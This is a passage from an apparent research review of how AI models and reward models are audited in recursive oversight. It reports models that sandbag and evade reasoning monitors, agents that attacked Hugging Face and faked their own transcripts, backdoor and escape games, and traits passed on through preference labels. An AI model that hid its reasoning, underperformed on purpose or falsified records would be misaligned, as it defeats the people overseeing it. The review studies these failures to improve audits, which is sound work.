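Here $\sigma_1$ is the component's size, and the vectors $u_1$ and $v_1$ give its direction. The paper reports that this isolates planted behaviours, because the behavioural changes from narrow training are concentrated in few directions. It also offers a behavioural method that exaggerates the differences between the two models' token probabilities, so that words the trained model would rarely produce appear in the output. Both methods need the earlier model for comparison, which A2's developer would have.

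*AuditBench* doesn't measure false alarms. Every model had a planted behaviour, and an audit counted as a success if any of ten guesses was right. An auditor who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name the same ten every time and succeed on 71% of the models without examining any. The agent didn't know the list, but unlike a developer auditing A2, it knew there was something to find.

The benchmark also didn't test whether the features that gave the agent its clues caused the behaviour. In the regulation example, the agent's follow-up question about AI policy confirmed the bias but didn't show whether the features caused it.

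These results are a good reason to improve prompting tools before relying on an autoencoder to find unknown faults in policies. They are weaker evidence against internal inspection in general, because the main results come from one base model and one auditor, and newer internal tools may be easier for an auditor to use.

### Inspection in Anthropic's audits

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, from Anthropic. Two copies of a language model are trained together. The first turns an activation $h$ into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild $h$ from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild $h$ closely, so the descriptions have to carry information about $h$.

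An auditor can read the descriptions without interpreting thousands of features. But the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, and the two copies could in principle learn a code that misleads people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. In an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This is more encouraging than the *AuditBench* results.

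The tool was also used in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, where it revealed cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. A finding like this could help expose a version of A2 that writes safe queries only when it recognises a test.

Evidence from a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, is closer to a causal test. According to the technology website All Things How, fewer than 1% of transcripts in the main behavioural audit mentioned evaluation. But when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic noted that this needed further work and hadn't fully resolved it before release. A proper test would also suppress unrelated directions as a control. Still, counting how often a model mentions being tested seems a poor way to measure whether it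 behaves differently in a test.

The headline alignment result for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, comes from behavioural testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated audit across thousands of simulated scenarios as the company's most comprehensive alignment test, and reports the best scores of any model so far. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

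A high score on simulated scenarios doesn't show whether the model recognised them as simulations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluation more often than the company believes. METR (2026), an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models, did not resolve this question for Opus 5.5. Its pre-release tests examined whether the model could speed up AI research and did not assess its alignment.

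*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an online critique of an earlier assessment, adds that the models acting as evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they evaluated, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. *Section 4b*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a test of one version of this problem. Telling that model or Opus 4.6 that Claude had written a transcript changed its rating by less than 0.2 points out of 10. This is reassuring about favouritism, but the models could still share blind spots.

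### When written reasoning becomes less informative

Much behavioural evaluation of current models depends on the reasoning they write before they act. If A2 writes "I can't fix this function, so I'll delete the test", a monitor can catch the shortcut without inspecting the code or the activations. This works only while the model keeps writing down such reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, has better control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to the news site Forkast, the measure of control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors on sabotage tasks.

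OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. But *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the model's system card as saying that monitorability also fell on OpenAI's standard evaluations.

Astra behaved better than its predecessor overall, receiving roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That comparison is less certain if the monitor that raised the flags relied partly on written reasoning. The number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and the share of misbehaviour the monitor recognises, so halving either would halve the number of flags. Checking a sample of the results another way, such as by comparing files before and after each task, would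 help to distinguish the two explanations.

Part of the concern is that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written tokens. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

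When a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, one form of behavioural evaluation gets weaker, but people can still test programs, look for altered files and vary the requests. The weaker reasoning also isn't evidence that activations would provide the missing information. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond written reasoning, but its overview gives no results from internal tools.

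Written reasoning can still reveal a lot when it is candid. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

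They concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents already had a way to produce correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in an unintended way. The agents' reasoning and messages explained their behaviour better than a list of their actions, which might have looked like simple theft.

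The investigation also shows what can go wrong with behavioural evidence. Agents looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained passages the agents had successfully faked, all on a small scale. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They used about $400,000 of computing credits. They also knew from the start that something had gone wrong, unlike a developer checking A2 before release.

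The agents included GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reasoning is easier to monitor than Astra's, so the same method might reveal less about a newer model. The method also can't easily explain where the behaviour came from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Investigators would need to inspect the rewards as well as the agents to find out.

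### A comparison for reward models

These results all concern policies, and the ranking of tools may be quite different for reward models. The best tools in *AuditBench* work by making a model write something revealing, which a scalar reward model can't do. But developers don't normally train a reward model to hide its preferences, and both kinds of tool are easier to use when there is only a single score to explain. RewardExplainer and sparse autoencoders have each found biases in reward models, but their developers didn't compare them using the same auditor and budget.

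Researchers could run that comparison as follows:

1. Train 60 reward models from one language model on pairs of code reviews and programs. In 40 of them, change some labels to plant one of 20 faults, each at two strengths. Leave the other 20 alone. The faults should range from a liking for confident wording to a preference for unsafe database queries.
2. Give the same AI agent one of three sets of tools: scores alone, scores with automatic editing of responses, or both of these with autoencoder features and activation patching. Hold the total computing constant, including any helper models.
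3. Let the agent name one fault or report that it found none. If it names one, it must also predict which edits to new responses will raise or lower the score.
4. Test the predictions on new pairs. If the agent based its claim on internal features, suppress them and check that the planted preference weakens while other preferences stay the same.

The value of inspection would be the difference between the shares of faults found with the second and third sets of tools, at the same false-alarm rate. A fourth set, with features from a random encoder instead of the trained one, would show whether the agent learned something from the features or only benefited from having a list of suggestions.

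Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 65% one takes about 170 independent audits per set of tools, by the usual statistical standards. Five audits of each faulty model would give 200. But repeated audits of the same fault aren't independent, so adding new kinds of fault would be more useful than repeating audits. *AuditBench* has the same limitation, with 896 audits per set of tools but only 14 behaviours.

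The 20 reward models without planted faults would still have biases, because reward models inherit preferences from the language models they start from. An agent might report a real bias that nobody had planted, and researchers would count it as a false alarm if they only checked it against the list of planted faults. They would have to judge each claim by whether its predictions came true on the new pairs.

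## Whether internal checks stop errors passing from one level to the next

When an audit misses a fault in A1, people use A1's bad reviews to judge A2. In the code example, overconfident reviews led people to choose unsafe programs, and reward model 2 learned that preference from their choices. Leike and colleagues left open whether such mistakes grow at the next level or die out. They hoped developers could make them die out, for instance by using several assistants together or by training agents to look for and counteract mistakes.

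### The induction argument

Leike and colleagues suggest that if developers could keep errors from building up, they could argue by induction that every agent in the series is aligned. A proof by induction shows that a statement is true of all positive whole numbers by showing that it is true of 1 and that, whenever it is true of one number, it is true of the next. Here, the first part is that people can train A1 well because they can judge its work unaided. The second part is that people can train A*k* well with help from a well-trained A*k*−1.

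No trained agent is perfect, so the step has to allow for some error. A simple model, which isn't part of the proposal, shows what this requires. Let $e_k$ be the share of A*k*'s outputs that are faulty, with $e_0 = 0$, and suppose that

$$e_k = g\,e_{k-1} + b.$$

Here $b$ is the new error that each level adds, and $g$ measures how strongly the previous level's errors carry over. If $b$ is 1%, the error after four levels is about 1.9% when $g$ is 0.5, 4% when $g$ is 1, and 8.1% when $g$ is 1.5. If $g$ is below 1, the error never exceeds $b/(1-g)$, which is 2% when $g$ is 0.5. If $g$ is 1 or more, the error keeps growing as levels are added.

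Training could push $g$ well above 1, because it favors whatever scores highly. A1 might wrongly approve only one kind of program in a hundred, but if that kind is easy to write, A2 may learn to write little else. People also have fewer chances to correct such errors at later levels. Leike and colleagues expect a person's share of the evaluation to shrink as $k$ grows, while assistants fill in more of the details.

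The argument can fail in other ways. A value of $g$ measured at level 2 might not hold at level 5, where the tasks are harder. The starting point can be false, as it is in the code example, where people at level 1 chose the wrong reviews. And if no assistant checks some aspect of the outcome, limiting the assistants' errors doesn't help. Leike and colleagues propose that one agent suggest how to divide up the evaluation and another criticise the plan for omissions, but this fails if both overlook the same thing.

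### Experiments on one step and estimates for several

Errors sometimes shrink from one level to the next. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on answers from supervisors with 1 to 3 billion. The supervisors had already learned the tasks and answered 79.2% of questions correctly, averaged over 15 language tasks. Training raised the larger models' average from 75.1% to 82.5%, above that of their supervisors. The larger models gained more when their mistakes had initially been less similar to their supervisors' mistakes.

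This was a single step, on tasks with fixed answers. Unlike A2, the larger models couldn't raise a score by seeking out cases the supervisor would misjudge.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated success over several steps when the stronger system tries to evade oversight. They had language models play games in which one player, the Guard, tries to stop another, the Houdini. They gave each player an Elo rating, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings determines the chance of winning. In nested oversight, a Guard oversees a somewhat stronger model, which then becomes the Guard for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so if the Guard and Houdini at step $j$ have ratings $G_j$ and $H_j$, the overall chance of success is

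$$p = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H_j - G_j)/400}}.$$

Adding steps narrows the gap at each step but creates more chances to fail. Suppose the final Houdini is rated 300 points above the first Guard, so that a single step would succeed 15% of the time, and that both roles improve equally with general ability. If Guards have a 200-point advantage over Houdinis of the same general ability, the best plan has two steps and succeeds 18% of the time. With a 700-point advantage, it has six steps and succeeds 76% of the time. Recursion therefore helps a lot only if catching a fault is much easier than hiding one.

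The table gives the estimates for the four games when the final model is 400 points more capable than the first Guard. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
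| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In Backdoor Code, which is closest to the running example, the Houdini had to alter a program so that it passed its original tests, gave a wrong output on one chosen input, and didn't make the Guard suspicious. More capable Houdinis won more often, mainly because more of their backdoors worked; the working ones were no harder to spot.

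Engels and colleagues extrapolated these figures by running only single steps and multiplying the estimated chances, and they warn that dependence between real steps could make errors compound or fade. They also told the models to evade oversight, whereas A2 writes unsafe queries because people rewarded such queries. The Guards used no internal tools, so we can't tell from the study how much such tools would help.

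### Four levels with invented numbers

Suppose that 20% of levels develop a fault, and that behavioural evaluation catches 80% of faults, which developers then repair. Faults would then survive at 4% of levels. If the levels are independent, the chance that at least one fault survives across four levels is $1 - 0.96^4$, or about 15%. An internal check could lower this chance by catching faults that behavioural evaluation misses.

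Now suppose that developers add an internal check at each level, and that it catches a share $c$ of the faults that behavioural evaluation missed. The chance becomes

$$1 - \big(1 - 0.04\,(1 - c)\big)^4.$$

| Share of the remaining faults that the internal check catches | Chance that at least one fault survives |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| A quarter | 11% |
| Half | 8% |
| Nine tenths | 2% |

An internal check reduces the errors passed to the next level only if it catches faults that behavioural evaluation misses. A probe that detects 80% of all faults would add nothing if behavioural evaluation already finds the same 80%. To estimate $c$, a developer therefore has to test the probe on faults that got past behavioural evaluation.

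False alarms add up in the same way. If the check wrongly flags 10% of levels that are sound, it will flag about 34% of runs in which all four levels are sound. A developer who inspects both the reward model and the policy at every level makes eight checks and will flag 57% of sound runs. To flag only 10% of sound runs with four checks, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 2.6%.

Most alarms would also be false. Out of 100 levels, four still have a fault after behavioural evaluation. A check that catches two of these also flags about ten levels without a fault, so only about one alarm in six is real. Developers would need a second test, such as suppressing the suspicious feature, before they threw away a trained model.

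The calculation assumes that the levels are independent. If they were so alike that either all four had a surviving fault or none did, only 4% of runs would have one. But in those runs every assistant would have the fault, so none could help people notice it.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Different language models often fail on the same inputs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. This agreement was higher for more accurate models and for models from the same company. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, those with the same architecture also agreed more when both were wrong. When one model grades another, a mistake they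 share is marked correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones.

Goel and colleagues found the same favouritism with nine judges and 39 models, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model above a larger, more accurate Llama model. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which is a bad sign for a scheme whose assistants have to keep improving.

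Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often current models make the same mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges each err on 8% of pairs, the second would catch 92% of the first's mistakes if their errors were independent. With shared mistakes 7.7 times as common, it would catch only about 38%.

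For a group of $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, Hossain and colleagues calculate an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

The errors of ten judges built from smaller open models had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Errors correlated at only 0.07 between frontier and open models, so a developer could make the judges' errors more independent by mixing the two. But a majority vote of the three frontier judges alone was slightly more accurate than that of the mixed group, 93.3% against 91.5%.

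Judges can share a blind spot even when the average correlation between their votes is low. In one test, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on response pairs where judges biased by response order tended to agree on the wrong one. The correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, but their majority decisions became less reliable.

Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two types, language models and decision models, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters, but the data can't separate that disagreement from other causes, such as shared training.

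Similar evidence exists for code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents should replace human reviewers, but concedes that a reviewer from the same model family may miss the vulnerabilities the family tends to write. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study in which tests written by language models targeted mistakes typical of language models and neglected the more varied mistakes of human programmers. It adds that none of the papers it reviewed directly measured shared failures when one model writes code and another reviews it with no outside standard.

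Recursive reward modelling makes shared mistakes even more likely, because Leike and colleagues allow all the agents to share parameters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a similar design, in which two copies of a model compete to point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. Competition gives each copy a reason to look for flaws, but doesn't help it recognise one that neither understands. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that recursive reward modelling and debate may fail because neither has a good way to combine correlated evidence.

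All these studies compare judgements that models express in their outputs. A probe reads activations, so its mistakes could be more independent. The best evidence for this is that activations helped Jiang and colleagues catch nearly all the shortcuts in Qwen's programs that simple features of the code had missed, compared with the half assumed in the invented example. But on Llama the activations added nothing, and a probe trained on labels from people who trust A1 would share their mistakes.

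### Traits that pass through scores

Errors might also pass between models without any mistaken statement that an auditor could find. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) told one copy of a Qwen model to love a particular animal and used it to judge number sequences written by another copy. For each prompt, they compared each sequence's probability under this instruction with its probability under a neutral one. They labelled the sequence with the highest relative probability as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. Training on these labels increased the second copy's preference for the animal, though least for pandas, and in some cases a second round strengthened the effect. This comparison with a neutral instruction isolates the bias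 far more than ordinary judging would.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used the judge's full score as the reward instead. The models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and wrote invented words or numbers. Of 48 versions of the experiment, 17 showed clear transfer. The transfer disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favourite animals. They detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

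The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%, and in several versions the animals the models named hardly changed. Researchers also dispute what causes the original effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer is most consistent between models with a common origin, though other researchers have found it between different models when the training queries cover many subjects.

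If the effect holds for ordinary reward models, building reward model 2 and A2 from the same language model could let a trait pass from one to the other, even if every individual score looked reasonable. An internal check might give some warning. Before training, Kim and Choi used gradients to measure whether the outputs a judge favoured would also move the student towards the judge's animal. Transfer was rare when this alignment was near zero, but strong alignment didn't guarantee transfer. The method also requires a developer to know which trait to look for.

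### When an assistant interprets the next agent

Leike and colleagues suggest that A*k*−1 could help people by interpreting A*k*'s internals, but they also give a network's activations as an example of something too high-dimensional for people to evaluate directly. Interpreting A2 is therefore a task that people can't easily judge, and they might have to use another reward model to train an assistant for it.

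Suppose A1 reviews A2's code and also writes reports on A2's activations. People compare two of these reports. In one, A1 confidently states that A2 shows no sign of treating the query as unsafe. In the other, A1 states that several active features are hard to interpret. If people prefer the first, training makes A1's reports on A2 as overconfident as its reviews. The developer would then appear to have two checks on A2, one behavioural and one internal, but the same fault in A1 would have made both unreliable.

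A developer can reduce this risk by rewarding accurate predictions instead of persuasive reports. A1 could name a feature, predict how A2's programs will change without it, and receive a reward only if the prediction comes true, however confident it sounds. RewardExplainer learned to explain reward models in a similar way, through edits to responses. But this tests only what A1 reports. To find what it omits, people would have to test it on agents with planted faults, and success on those may not carry over to faults that nobody thought to plant.

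Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose correcting for an evaluator's mistaken beliefs. They assume that a person values an outcome by adding up the strengths of its features, each multiplied by a weight. If feature $\omega$ has true strength $\lambda_\omega$ and the person gives it weight $R_\omega$, the outcome's real value is $\sum_\omega \lambda_\omega R_\omega$. But the person's feedback reflects $\sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega R_\omega$, where $\epsilon_\omega$ is the strength the person believes the feature has.

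On this view, someone who picks A2's unsafe program because A1 called it safe has expressed a preference for safety. A developer who knew what the person believed could reward safe programs instead of the one the person picked. Lang and Forré draw on work with sparse autoencoders to suggest that a model's internal features might help to represent such beliefs. Their work is theoretical, and the developer would still need another way to find out which programs are safe.

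### Where a check is worth most

In the code example, a developer could look for the original fault at three points. By the time the fault reaches A2, it has changed form and takes much more work to correct.

| Where the check takes place | What the fault looks like | What the developer has to redo | What the fault affects if the check misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1, before A1's training | Higher scores for confident reviews | Reward model 1 | A1, reward model 2 and A2 |
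| A1, before it assists anyone | Confident verdicts that are often wrong | Reward model 1 and A1 | Reward model 2 and A2 |
| A2, before its release | Unsafe database queries | Both levels, including people's judgements of programs | Customers |

Checking reward model 1 takes the fewest resources. The developer can compare its scores for confident and hesitant versions of the same review, then run internal tests that take minutes or hours of computing if the result is unclear. But these checks can't reveal faults that arise only during A1's training, and even a sound reward model can amplify a bias in the policy's responses.

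Checking A1 covers both sources of error before anyone makes an assisted judgement. People can give it programs with known security holes and count how many it approves. A probe could help if A1's activations differ between safe and unsafe queries when its reviews don't. If the developer can do only one thorough inspection before level 2, A1 is probably the best model to inspect, because its faults reach reward model 2 mainly through its reviews.

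*The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports some evidence that early checks help, from a medical system in which tiers of AI agents oversee one another. The lower tiers caught as many as 24% of individual agents' errors before they could compound, and removing those tiers reduced safety more than any other change the researchers tested. However, these agents checked one another's work on cases and did not train one another.

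In an invented example with four levels, an early internal check does less to prevent the release of a faulty final agent than a late check that can recognise inherited faults. Each surviving fault carries through to all later levels, and the developer can run only one check, which catches half of the remaining faults at its level. Without it, the average number of faulty levels is 0.38. A check at level 1 reduces this to 0.31, while a check at level 4 that finds only the faults arising there reduces it to 0.37. If the level 4 check also recognises inherited faults, it catches half of all faulty final agents, and the chance of releasing one falls from 15% to 7.5%. The level 1 check lowers that chance only to 13%.

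A2 therefore needs a final check even if A1 has passed inspection, and that check shouldn't rely on A1 or on labels from people who used A1's reviews. For the login function, a security engineer could try to break in, or people could write down in advance how the program must handle user input and test whether it does. The developer also needs to repeat these checks if training continues. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that revising an evaluator on outputs it previously selected may reinforce its blind spots. Reward model 2 would be at risk of this if people kept using the same A1 to help them judge the programs that reward model 2 favoured.
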